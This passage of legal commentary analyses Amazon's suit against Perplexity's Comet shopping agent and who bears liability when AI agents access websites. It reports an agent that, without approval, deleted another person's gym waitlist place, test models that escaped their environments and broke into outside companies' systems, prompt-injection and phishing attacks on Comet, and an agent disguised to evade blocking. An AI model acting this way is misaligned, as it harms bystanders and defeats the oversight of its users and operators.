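The possible criminal penalties are heavy for something as ordinary as shopping online. Under the CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030), a first offense of the kind Amazon alleged carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years in some circumstances, such as when the offender acted for private financial gain. A convicted person also forfeits property used in the crime, which for a Comet user would presumably include her computer. Unlike Amazon, a prosecutor doesn't need to prove a loss of $5,000 to convict someone of the basic offense.

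On the usual reading of the act, though, the ordinary user hasn't violated it. She has a working password to her own account, and in the Ninth Circuit, breaking a website's rules about software doesn't by itself make her access unauthorized. The panel repeated the court's 2012 warning in *Nosal* against turning "otherwise innocuous behavior into federal crimes simply because a computer is involved."

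Amazon's theory might have weakened this protection by making customers accomplices, as the judges feared. The act punishes conspiracy as severely as the offense itself. But conspiracy and aiding and abetting both generally require a person to know the facts that make up the crime and to want it to happen, and most shoppers don't know what Amazon wrote to Perplexity. The risk would have fallen mainly on customers who had followed the dispute.

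Under the panel's reading, the user is the one who accesses the site, so her own authorization is what matters, and Amazon could revoke it. If Amazon closed a customer's account because she used the Assistant, and she then sent the Assistant back in through her husband's account, she would be in much the same position as Power Ventures after Facebook's letter.

The case is harder when a customer gets a personal letter telling her to stop using agents but her account stays open. *Power Ventures* gives weight to an explicit refusal. However, she is still allowed to shop by hand, so in the terms of *Van Buren* the gate to her account looks open. A court that treated the letter as closing the gate would be punishing her for her choice of tool.

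Amazon would also struggle to sue a single shopper under the CFAA, because it would have to trace $5,000 of loss to that shopper's own violation. The staff hours that Judge Chesney counted were spent on stopping Comet as a whole. California's CDAFA has no such minimum, so a claim under it would be more practical, but Amazon would still have to show that the shopper lacked permission.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". That wording covers users as well as companies. But the order applies only to access that is already illegal, and it can't make it a crime for users to shop in their own accounts.

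### Amazon's terms for its customers

Amazon's terms of service are a more obvious way to control its customers than the criminal law, and a footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to use them to restrict customers' use of agents. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that such terms may now become more important to companies that want to restrict agents.

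Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), in the version dated May 30, 2025, about six weeks before Comet came out, already contained a section on agents. It applies to anybody who uses an agent on Amazon's services or allows one to operate there, and it defines an agent as software or a service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. The main rules are these:

- The agent must identify itself at all times, by putting "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string of every request.
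- It must not pass for a person, for instance by imitating the speed of human typing or by completing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs.
- It must answer truthfully if Amazon tries to find out whether it is a human or a computer.
- It must not get around any measure meant to block or limit agents.
- It must stay away altogether if Amazon has asked it to.

The May 2025 version of Amazon's terms reserves the company's right to decide, "at our sole discretion", whether and how any agent enters the site. It sets no fixed limit confining agents to the site's public parts, although the law firm Cooley describes Amazon's terms as doing so.

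A Comet user has almost no way to comply with these rules except to switch the Assistant off before she shops. Perplexity decides what the user-agent string contains, and identifying the Assistant accurately there wouldn't be enough, because Amazon has asked Perplexity to keep it out. She could argue that she never promised to follow these rules, since several are phrased as things that "Agents must" do, and software can't agree to a contract. A court would probably not find this persuasive, because the section begins by stating when its terms apply to "you", the customer.

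She could more reasonably say that she had never read them. In his comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman worries that such contractual barriers could accidentally expose people to serious legal risk unless they check that they have permission for every service they visit.

The terms let Amazon refuse service, close accounts and cancel orders in its sole discretion, so it doesn't strictly need to show a breach first. It could also sue for breach of contract, but then it would have to show what the breach had cost it. If a customer's agent bought a coffee grinder, Amazon still made a sale. It may have lost the chance to show her some advertisements, but the loss from one customer is unlikely to justify the expense of suing.

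Closing the account is therefore the more credible threat, especially to somebody who pays for Prime and orders every week. But Amazon would lose a good customer, which may partly explain why, as Wu noted, there are no such closures in the record.

If Amazon and a customer had a dispute over an agent, the public might never learn the outcome. Under the 2025 version of the terms, disputes went to courts in King County, Washington. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) reports that on August 14, 2026, ten days after the ruling, Amazon replaced this with binding individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. The two sides must first negotiate for 60 days. Disputes that qualify can still go to small claims court. Customers accept the change by continuing to use Amazon, and cannot opt out.

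PPC Land points out that one arbitrator's decision sets no precedent for other customers' cases. Arbitrators could therefore repeatedly consider whether the rules on agents are enforceable, a question the panel left open, without settling it for anyone else. There is little reason to think Amazon made the change with agents in mind. The section on agents was not among the revisions it announced, and much of the new clause deals with mass claims like the roughly 75,000 that Echo speaker owners had filed by the time Amazon dropped arbitration in 2021.

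### When an agent goes further than its user asked

The CFAA's requirement that access be intentional is easy to apply when a customer asks an AI agent for a grinder and gets one, because she meant to visit Amazon, or at least to go shopping. The requirement is much harder to apply when an agent does something its user never wanted.

A small example came from Australia in August 2026. According to Schneier (2026) in *AI Genie in the Wild*, a man named Andrew set an AI agent called OpenClaw to book gym classes for him. Within minutes, the agent reported that it could book classes several weeks ahead, much further than the gym was supposed to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had removed another gym-goer from the list while testing what it could do. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD,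 2026), a government agency responsible for cybersecurity, wrote in a public notice that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it.

Australian law governs that incident. If it had happened in California, the panel's reading of "whoever" would mean that the software can't be the one who accessed the gym's computers. Andrew was allowed to enter the booking system but not to cancel a stranger's reservation, so the cancellation could count as exceeding his authorization. A court would have to decide whether it is enough that he intentionally sent the agent into the system, or whether he must also have intended it to go where he wasn't allowed. The second reading seems more likely to prevail because of the rule of lenity.

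Andrew is an imperfect example of an innocent user. By the time he asked about the waiting list, the agent had told him that it could get past the gym's limits, and one person can't move to the top of a list without somebody else moving down. Still, asking whether something is possible differs from ordering it. If he had read the agent's report and told it to do the same for next week's class, he would have found it much harder to deny intent.

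Judge Hinderaker asked at the June hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent and, as Brittain reported, also said that the 1986 law was "not really built" with AI in mind. After the ruling, EFF said such questions had turned out to be irrelevant because the Assistant is a tool. That is right in the coffee grinder example, since the customer supplies all the intent the statute requires.

When an agent strays from what its user wanted, treating it as a tool makes it hard to hold anyone criminally responsible. A tool has no intent, and the user didn't want the intrusion. If the agent works like Comet, the developer didn't enter the website either. Perhaps nobody has violated section 1030(a)(2), even though the intrusion harmed the person who lost her place. That result would not be unusual, because criminal law leaves many accidents to the civil courts.

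Much larger incidents that summer raised the same problem. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in July, with some safeguards reduced, when the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. The tests had been left connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no access. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler stresses that none of this happened in ordinary commercial use.

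OpenAI and Anthropic, not customers, set the tasks in these cases. Each was therefore both the developer and the user, and neither could argue that somebody else had accessed the computers. Their best defense is that they never intended the access. Techdirt reports a general consensus that CFAA violations are unlikely here, partly because the act requires intentional access and no human decided to break in.

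Masnick also writes that the models were doing what people had asked them to do, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. This is somewhat in tension with the consensus, because somebody who tells a program to break into things and then says she didn't mean that particular target is in a weaker position than somebody who asked for a gym class. But the testers had believed that the targets within reach were simulated or inside a closed environment, and it is hard to intend to enter a computer that you think the program can't reach. An ordinary user has no such excuse, since her agent is supposed to be on the internet, and a prosecutor will quote her if she types "get me into that class, whatever it takes".

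### Reckless and accidental damage

Two clauses of the CFAA look as if they might close this gap. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers a person who recklessly causes damage, and (a)(5)(C) covers one who causes damage and loss, even if she was not reckless about either. The act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, which seems broad enough to include deleting someone's place on a waiting list. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could be reckless in this sense if it deliberately disabled a capable model's safeguards and left the model some connection to outside networks.

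Both clauses are difficult to apply to the user because they cover only a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Such a person can be responsible for damage he didn't intend, but recklessness about the damage doesn't make up for a missing intention to enter.

The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't resolve this. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers and done damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker had sent a software update to a customer's vehicle and caused harm it hadn't intended. Both defendants meant to get their software into other people's machines and were surprised by the harm it did there, whereas the user of a straying agent didn't expect it to enter at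 all.

A user with a valid account has a further defense. Section 1030(a)(2) covers both people who enter without authorization and people who exceed the authorization they have, but the clauses on reckless and accidental damage cover only the first group. If Andrew's agent only went too far inside a system he was allowed to use, those clauses wouldn't apply to him. A neighboring clause, (a)(5)(A), applies even without unauthorized access, but only to someone who knowingly sends a harmful command and intends the damage. The act also bars civil suits for negligently designed software, so a careless developer can't be sued under it on that ground.

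The stranger who lost her place would have to rely on other law, most likely negligence, which covers harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for harm caused by an agent can be divided among several parties, including the user who gave it the task. So a user who has committed no crime could still owe damages.

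What counts as reasonable care for the user of an agent is still unclear. ASD advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve what they do, particularly where other users may be affected. An American court wouldn't have to follow Australian advice, but the more often official bodies publish such warnings, the harder it becomes for a user to argue that she couldn't have foreseen the harm. The losses will often be trivial, and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for negligence that costs a stranger only money. A user whose agent wiped a small business's records would face a more serious claim.

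### When the agent buys the wrong thing

Most users are much more likely to have an agent buy them the wrong product than to face a criminal charge. The panel's holding on access doesn't determine who pays for the mistaken purchase.

If a Comet user approves a purchase without looking closely and the wrong item arrives, she is in much the same position as someone who clicked too fast. Amazon's terms make it hard for her to blame the software, because a customer accepts "responsibility for all activities that occur under your account or password." She also agrees to the terms on behalf of her household and anyone else who uses the account, so she may be responsible for what an agent does even if her teenager turned it on.

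Amazon can thus hold a customer to an order while arguing in court that Perplexity, not the customer, accessed its computers. The two positions are compatible because paying for a purchase and accessing a computer are different acts.

In practice she would probably return the grinder under Amazon's ordinary returns policy. The terms let a customer return an item that Amazon itself sells if it is not as described, but this grinder is as described and just isn't the one she wanted. If it came from an independent seller on the site, she bought it directly from that seller, and Amazon disclaims responsibility. Checking her order history early might help, because Amazon generally doesn't charge the card until the order has entered the shipping process.

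The user's responsibility is harder to determine if an agent orders twelve grinders instead of one, or buys something without asking. The wording of Amazon's responsibility clause isn't limited to purchases the customer wanted. But a customer might set her agent to ask before buying, and the agent might then place an order because it followed instructions that a stranger planted in a web page. A court might hesitate to enforce the clause against her, because she never agreed to that order in any ordinary sense.

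The seller can fairly answer that the order came from the user's account, through her browser, and that she chose to use an agent. That answer is strongest if she had given the agent standing permission to buy things and it bought the kind of thing she had sent it for. It is also stronger if the agent hid that it was an agent, because the seller then had no reason to check whether a person had approved twelve grinders.

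## On what other grounds can a developer be held responsible?

Amazon and customers could both bring claims against Perplexity that don't depend on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Contract and tort law have their own tests, and the panel expressly left tort claims open. Amazon wants Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store, while a customer who wanted one coffee grinder but got twelve may want Perplexity to pay for the other eleven.

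WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, mentions three claims a website could bring: trespass to chattels, tortious interference, and circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). ZwillGen adds contract and copyright claims. Each would face serious difficulties against a shopping agent.

### What Amazon has claimed so far

Amazon's original complaint, from November 2025, made only two claims, one under the CFAA and one under the CDAFA. Reports disagree about which claims Amazon made because the complaint also discusses its terms of service. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent could define how AI is* lists violations of those terms alongside unauthorized access. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) mentions only the federal and state computer-fraud statutes, and the law firms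 that analyzed the ruling agree. Amazon used the violations of its terms to support its computer-fraud claims and did not sue for breach of contract.

Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had imposed significant costs on it and interfered with its customer relations, according to Retail Insight Network. Those are the kinds of facts a tort claim requires, but Amazon brought no tort claim either.

On September 21, 2026, eleven days after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon is now relying on contract law rather than hacking law, and that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

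But the accusation about the servers seems to matter more for the hacking claims. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers communicate directly with Amazon's, Perplexity would lose its most helpful fact, but Amazon would have to explain why its own expert had conceded that they don't.

These are only allegations so far. Perplexity can ask Judge Chesney to dismiss any claim that would fail even if everything Amazon alleges were true. As of December 5, 2026, no settlement, Supreme Court petition or ruling on the amended complaint had been reported. Amazon's deadline to petition the Supreme Court is December 9, 90 days after the Ninth Circuit refused rehearing, unless it gets an extension.

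The case is therefore still pending, although *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) says the appeals court dismissed it.

### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, Amazon would have to prove that it had a contract with Perplexity, that Perplexity broke it, and that Amazon lost something as a result. It wouldn't matter whose computer contacted Amazon's. A website can also win on contract after losing on hacking law at the preliminary stage, as LinkedIn did in *hiQ* with its user agreement.

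A contract claim is difficult because it requires showing that Perplexity agreed to Amazon's terms. Comet's users accepted them when they opened their accounts, but a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. Amazon's best evidence is "Buy with Pro", because Perplexity presumably had to accept the terms to open the accounts it used for those orders.

Perplexity can answer that Comet doesn't use those accounts. A federal judge in San Francisco accepted a similar argument in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, had Facebook and Instagram accounts, but the judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid it from collecting public data while logged out. The comparison is imperfect because the Assistant works inside password-protected accounts, though those accounts belong to the customers.

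Amazon also says that in November 2024 Perplexity promised to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms. If that promise was a binding contract, Amazon wouldn't need to rely on its standard terms. A court would ask what Amazon gave in return, such as agreeing not to take action over "Buy with Pro", and whether the promise covered a browser Perplexity hadn't yet released. In its October 2025 letter, Amazon said Perplexity had "changed course", which suggests Amazon took the promise to cover agents in general. Perplexity may dispute Amazon's account of the conversation.

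If Amazon relies on its standard terms, Perplexity could try to hold Amazon to the dispute clauses in those terms and argue that a contract claim doesn't belong in a San Francisco court.

The money at stake may also be small. Contract damages only compensate for a loss, and Amazon earns its usual revenue when the Assistant buys a grinder. Amazon's largest claim would probably be the cost of detecting and blocking Comet. An order to stay out would be worth much more to Amazon, but to grant one, a court would have to find that money wasn't an adequate remedy.

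### Interference with Amazon's customers

Perplexity can be liable for getting customers to break Amazon's terms even if it never accepted those terms itself. To prove interference with contract in California, a plaintiff must show that it had a valid contract with someone else, that the defendant knew about the contract and acted intentionally to cause a breach or disruption, that a breach or disruption occurred, and that damage resulted.

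The August ruling fits this claim well. If the customer is the one who enters Amazon's store, she is also the one who breaks Amazon's rules on agents, and Perplexity supplies the means, including the user-agent string that hides the Assistant. Amazon's letters make it hard for Perplexity to deny knowing about the rules.

Amazon has since told customers about the rules more directly. Constantin reports that when Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, it told Muse's users in a popup that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated terms "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had already declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse. A popup like this would help Amazon prove both the breach and the developer's knowledge of it.

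The closest precedent is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit considered Glider, a program that played the early levels of *World of Warcraft* for its users. Blizzard, which made the game, prohibited such programs. After Blizzard introduced detection software and banned most of Glider's users, MDY, Glider's developer, changed the program to avoid detection. The court found that Blizzard had established every element of interference except that MDY had acted improperly, which it left for trial.

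Glider's users ran the program on their own computers, as Comet's users do, and that didn't end the claim against its maker. But the court applied Arizona law, and a bot that lets someone advance through a game without effort can spoil it for other players, while a shopping agent that buys paper towels doesn't obviously harm other shoppers.

California law gives Perplexity another defense. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that interfering with a contract that either side may end at will requires an independently wrongful act, meaning one that is unlawful for another reason. Amazon's customers can leave at any time, and Amazon reserves the right to close their accounts. Under the August ruling, Amazon can't easily rely on a CFAA violation as the wrongful act. It might argue that Comet's disguise as Chrome was deceptive, though such disguises are common among browsers.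 It could also argue that *Ixchel* protects those who persuade a customer to end a contract, but not those who help a customer break its terms while it is still in force.

Damage is a weak point for Amazon here too. The panel found its evidence of a spoiled shopping experience abstract, but the panel was considering irreparable harm, and a claim for money requires only a measurable loss. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (2026), advise retailers to keep records of warning letters, blocks, evasion, security harms and disruption to their business. Amazon has plenty of evidence of warnings, blocks and evasion but, from what has emerged so far, not much of security harms or disruption.

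### Getting around a technical block

Section 1201 of the DMCA, a 1998 copyright law, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits making or offering technology, or any part of a product, that is primarily designed to circumvent such a measure.

Liability under that second rule does not depend on the question the panel decided, because a company that supplies the tool can be liable even if only its customers use it. Comet as a whole is plainly not a circumvention tool, since most of what it does is ordinary browsing. But the rule also covers parts of a product, so Amazon could focus on the update that it says got past its block. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each violation without proof of loss, which could add up quickly for a popular browser.

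Blizzard won on this ground. The Ninth Circuit held that MDY had violated section 1201 by selling a program that evaded Warden, and that Blizzard didn't have to show any link to copyright infringement. (The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, does require such a link.)

The same decision also shows where Amazon's claim is weakest. The court held that Warden controlled access only to the live experience of playing on Blizzard's servers, not to the game's code, images and sounds, which players could open on their own computers without passing Warden. Amazon's product descriptions and photographs are mostly on public pages. The information behind the sign-in includes things like addresses, order numbers and delivery dates, which are facts, and copyright doesn't protect facts. Amazon may own a copyright in the design of its checkout page, but that would be an odd basis for deciding who may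 buy from the site.

Amazon would also have to show that its block controlled access to a work, even though the customer could open the same page in Chrome with her own password. This resembles the dispute over whether a block on software closes a gate under *Van Buren*, but the DMCA is worded differently. It defines circumvention to include avoiding or bypassing a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner", and on these pages that owner is often Amazon, not the customer.

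### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is the tort of intentionally interfering with someone else's movable property. Courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. Amazon's complaint called Perplexity's conduct a trespass, but evidently used the word to describe hacking.

In California, the main obstacle is *Intel v. Hamidi*, which the state's supreme court decided 4–3 in 2003. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six e-mails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employees over almost two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to block his messages, but he got around this by sending from different computers. The court still ruled for him, because his messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked.

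Intel had pointed to the time its staff spent trying to keep the e-mails out, but the court thought it circular to count efforts to prevent a tort as damage caused by the tort. That reasoning seriously weakens Amazon's position, because its best-documented loss is the time its engineers spent blocking Comet. That time did help Amazon under the CFAA, at least before Judge Chesney, because the statute has its own definition of loss.

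Amazon would do better with evidence that agents burden its servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge barred a price-comparison site from sending automated searches to eBay. The site sent up to 100,000 requests a day, only one or two percent of eBay's traffic, but the judge worried that other companies would do the same if he allowed it. The *Hamidi* court accepted that such a threat to a computer system could be enough.

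Comet's visits probably don't come close to that. An agent may open more pages than a person would before choosing a grinder, but its visit often replaces one the customer would have made, and Amazon runs one of the largest computing businesses in the world. The argument would be stronger for a small shop whose site slowed down whenever thousands of agents checked its prices. It would also apply to public pages, where *hiQ* makes the CFAA hard to use.

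A trespass claim against the developer wouldn't necessarily fail just because the requests came from customers' computers, since someone who induces others to commit a tort can be liable along with them. But the customers must have committed a tort, and their requests are a trespass only if they harm the servers.

### People whom an agent harms

All of these claims belong to the website's operator. The customer with twelve grinders, or the Australian gym-goer who lost her place on a waiting list, would more likely sue for negligence or over a defective product.

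Negligence requires a duty to take care, a failure to do so, and harm caused by that failure. A developer would have trouble arguing that prompt injection was unforeseeable, since security researchers have written about it for years. It is harder to say what a careful developer should do about a problem that nobody fully knows how to fix. Asking the user to approve every purchase is an obvious precaution, and Comet does this. If a prompt injection led another agent to buy things without asking, the lack of an approval step would be good evidence of carelessness.

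Under California product liability law, a company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. Judges have long hesitated to treat software as a product, but some are becoming more willing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for her claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

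Negligence and product liability work best for physical injury or property damage, not for lost money. A shopping agent rarely causes such harm. But an agent that ignored a user's peanut allergy when ordering her groceries would expose its developer to a much more serious claim than one that bought too many grinders.

For the grinders, her contract with Perplexity probably matters more. Software companies usually disclaim responsibility for mistakes and limit what a customer can recover. These terms don't bind a stranger like the gym-goer, who never agreed to them, but she still has to prove a loss that the law will compensate.

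### Can a developer blame the AI?

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars one defense to such claims. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of her claim, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. If an agent deletes a small business's records, the developer can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the user removed the safeguards. Because the law also covers people who use AI, the user can't blame the agent's autonomy either.

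AB 316 would have made little difference to the dispute over access. Perplexity blamed the user, never the Assistant's autonomy, and the law still lets a defendant argue that another person was responsible. A California statute also could not change what "access" means in the federal CFAA. AB 316 matters more when an agent does something nobody asked for, because the developer and the user would then both be tempted to blame the software.

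*Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring, goes further toward making a software company responsible for decisions its product makes for customers. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the same federal district court as Judge Chesney, allowed much of the case to go forward. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had alleged that employers handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Judge Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an e-mail program, which an employer may also use in hiring but which doesn't take part in the decision. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age claim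 on behalf of other applicants over 40 nationwide. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anybody.

The comparison with Workday helps Amazon in one way. Judge Lin focused on who took part in the decision rather than whose computers were communicating, and Perplexity's model takes part in choosing a grinder much as Workday's software takes part in choosing an applicant. She also treated the company as the agent, while the Ninth Circuit panel focused on whether the software was a person.

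But the discrimination laws mention agents expressly, and the CFAA provision Amazon relies on does not. Congress wanted to stop employers from avoiding those laws by handing their hiring to somebody else. A shopper who uses Perplexity isn't avoiding any such duty, and treating Perplexity as her agent might even help Perplexity, since an agent can often rely on the permission of the person it works for. *Mobley* would be more useful to someone harmed by a decision of a developer's model, such as a seller whom a shopping agent unlawfully excluded, than to a website that objects to the agent's presence.

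## Should a website be able to turn away an agent that a customer has chosen?

Judge Chesney seems to have regretted that the law, as she read it, lets Amazon keep an agent out. At the March hearing, days before she granted the injunction, she said that "people ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in", PPC Land reports. She described herself as "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute.

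### Amazon's reasons for refusing

Amazon's first reason is account security. In his October 2025 letter, Kaba cited two press reports about Comet. One described an attack called CometJacking, in which a single click could make the Assistant steal data, using simple encoding to get it past Perplexity's protections. The other described audits by Brave, a rival browser maker, and Guardio, a security company. In the audits, Comet read an obvious phishing e-mail, opened the malicious website and asked the user for her bank login without warning her.

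These are serious flaws, but neither example involves Amazon's store. A customer who gives her bank login to a fraudster loses money whether or not Amazon admits Comet. A hijacked agent already signed in to Amazon would better support Amazon's case, since it could order goods to a stranger's address. Amazon would have to deal with the complaint, and would find the fraud harder to spot if the agent looked like a customer using Chrome.

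In April the Software & Information Industry Association, which supports Amazon, told the court that if Perplexity won, any company running an agent could exploit any platform's password-protected systems without answering to the platform, as MLex's *Perplexity not authorized to access Amazon, software group tells US court* (2026) reports. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models makes this fear more plausible. But an agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to identify itself first, so a duty to identify agents mostly protects websites from careless developers rather than malicious ones.

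Amazon's second reason is that the Assistant gives Amazon's customers worse service. Kaba wrote that Amazon had spent billions of dollars on a shopping experience that takes account of reviews, delivery speed, return rates and each customer's history. He complained that Comet may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery, which can get it there sooner and save a shipment.

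Perplexity replied that the Assistant had been running for eight months before the injunction, and that Amazon still had no statement from an unhappy customer, no survey and no figures showing lost sales or traffic (quoted in MediaPost). Amazon measures its customers closely, so the lack of such evidence is telling. Amazon does pay for some of an agent's mistakes, for instance when a customer returns the wrong coffee grinder. But a customer who gets poor service from the Assistant can stop using it, so the risk of poor service seems a better reason for Amazon to warn her than to override her choice.

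The third reason is advertising. Sellers pay Amazon to get people's attention, and Amazon tries to remove visits by agents before it bills the sellers. Canopy Management, an agency that works for Amazon sellers, points out that Amazon and Perplexity basically agree on how this works. Perplexity's version is that agents have no eyes to see the ads. Agents that Amazon can't detect may cost sellers money, but that only gives Amazon a reason to want agents labeled. Its reason to keep them out is that it earns no ad money from the agents it does detect.

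### How much money is at stake

Amazon's advertising revenue was $68.6 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land, including $21.3 billion in the fourth quarter. Most of it comes from sponsored listings, the paid places in search results. Jeff Green, who runs the advertising company The Trade Desk, put their share at roughly 90 percent.

PPC Land argues that an agent finds what the customer asked for and never scrolls past sponsored listings, so advertising "ceases to have a function". That prediction may turn out to be right, but Amazon's advertising revenue still grew 23 percent in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter in which anybody could use Comet for free. An agent that reads a page of search results may also read the sponsored listings and pick one.

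Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus, which can track a product's price and buy the product automatically. By Amazon's count, more than 300 million people used Rufus in 2025, and it brought in nearly $12 billion in additional annualized sales. Amazon says people who use Rufus complete 60 percent more purchases, though people who are already about to buy something probably ask it more questions. On March 25, 2026, Amazon began charging US advertisers for clicks on AI-generated shopping prompts.

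So Amazon doesn't object to an AI model standing between customers and products, as long as the model is its own and it can sell advertising around it. EFF and Mozilla add in their brief that Rufus doesn't let customers compare prices across stores, which an agent like Comet's can do quickly. In their view, Amazon is protecting its control over what shoppers see.

Perplexity has commercial interests too. Its chief executive said in April 2025 that its browser would track users' online activity to build "hyper personalized" advertising profiles, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026). A shopper who avoids Amazon's advertisements may later see Perplexity's instead.

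### Does "Buy for Me" undercut Amazon's case?

Amazon also sends an agent into other companies' online stores. With "Buy for Me", a customer uses Amazon's app to pick a product that Amazon doesn't sell, and Amazon's agent buys it from another retailer's website. The number of products available through the feature grew from 65,000 at launch to more than half a million. PPC Land reports that Amazon often does this without the retailer's knowledge or permission, and that Perplexity found its own merchandise on offer.

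Perplexity made this into a legal argument called unclean hands, under which a court may refuse an injunction to a plaintiff that has behaved badly in the same matter. The argument is effective as a point about hypocrisy, because a retailer that unexpectedly finds its products in Amazon's app has had about as much say as Amazon had over Comet.

Buy for Me and Perplexity's agent differ in ways that weaken the comparison. Digital Content Next, a trade organization for publishers that supports Amazon, told the court that Buy for Me identifies itself as an agent, doesn't use customers' logins, doesn't get around sign-in pages and follows websites' instructions for automated visitors. If that is accurate, Amazon roughly follows the rules it sets for others, which are to identify yourself and to leave when asked. Perplexity's agent did neither. Digital Content Next isn't neutral, though, and one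 of its members, *The New York Times*, has licensed its content to Amazon since May 2025.

Buy for Me therefore mostly makes Amazon look inconsistent. It doesn't affect the general argument for a right to refuse, which a small shop with no agent of its own could make just as well, even against Amazon. But it does weaken Amazon's claim that a purchase by an agent is bad for the customer, since Amazon itself sends software to buy half a million products from other companies' websites.

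### Why publishers took Amazon's side

Two groups of publishers, Digital Content Next and News/Media Alliance, filed briefs supporting Amazon on April 29, 2026. Digital Content Next's members include the Associated Press, Fox News and *The Guardian*. News/Media Alliance (2026) represents more than 2,200 publishers. Many of the publishers in the two groups have pages that only subscribers can open.

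Agents are arguably a bigger threat to a newspaper than to a shop. Amazon still makes a sale when an agent buys a grinder, but a newspaper's product is the pages that the agent reads. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* that Digital Content Next fears an agent could use one subscriber's login to extract everything she can read, then summarize and distribute it for the developer's profit. Other readers might then see no reason to subscribe.

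Publishers also need to show advertisers that their readers are human. Salon, an online magazine, lost a mid-sized advertising buyer who was worried about the amount of automated traffic. Digital Content Next warns of an "arms race" in which publishers keep paying for better detection while agents get harder to detect.

Its figures are less helpful. The measurement company DoubleVerify found that one broad category of non-human traffic rose 86 percent in the second half of 2024 compared with a year earlier, and that AI scrapers accounted for 16 percent of the views from known bots in that category. These figures predate Comet, and scrapers collect pages in bulk, unlike an agent that a subscriber sends to read one article.

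Publishers are also concerned about licensing. News Corp and Meta signed a deal in March 2026 reportedly worth up to $50 million a year, and Digital Content Next argues that AI companies won't pay such sums if they can get in through readers' accounts. This is a fair worry, but publishers can already use copyright law against companies that copy and republish articles, without making it a computer crime to open the page.

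News/Media Alliance argues most plainly for a veto. It says a user may give an agent access "if, and only if, the website operator has reached an agreement" with the developer. It also describes the Assistant as circumventing Amazon's login page, but under the facts that Amazon and Perplexity agreed on, the customer signs in herself.

### Browsers, prices and the open web

EFF and Mozilla object to the veto. They argue that if a website could forbid any tool that changes how a customer uses it, it could forbid password managers and the screen readers that blind people rely on. Most websites wouldn't want to do that, but at least one large platform has been willing to use such a veto against a fairly harmless product. In 2020, Facebook cited state and federal anti-hacking laws in a legal threat to the developers of Friendly Social Browser, a small browser that let people customize how Facebook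 looked to them.

Their other main argument is that blocking comparison services can raise prices. Southwest Airlines, Ryanair and Craigslist have used the CFAA against services that gathered their listings or fares. Citing a 2021 law review article, EFF says that undermining fare comparison let airlines raise some prices by more than 20 percent, costing travelers an estimated $7.3 billion a year. Nobody has produced a similar estimate for shopping agents in this case, and an agent paid by stores could as easily steer customers toward those stores as inform them.

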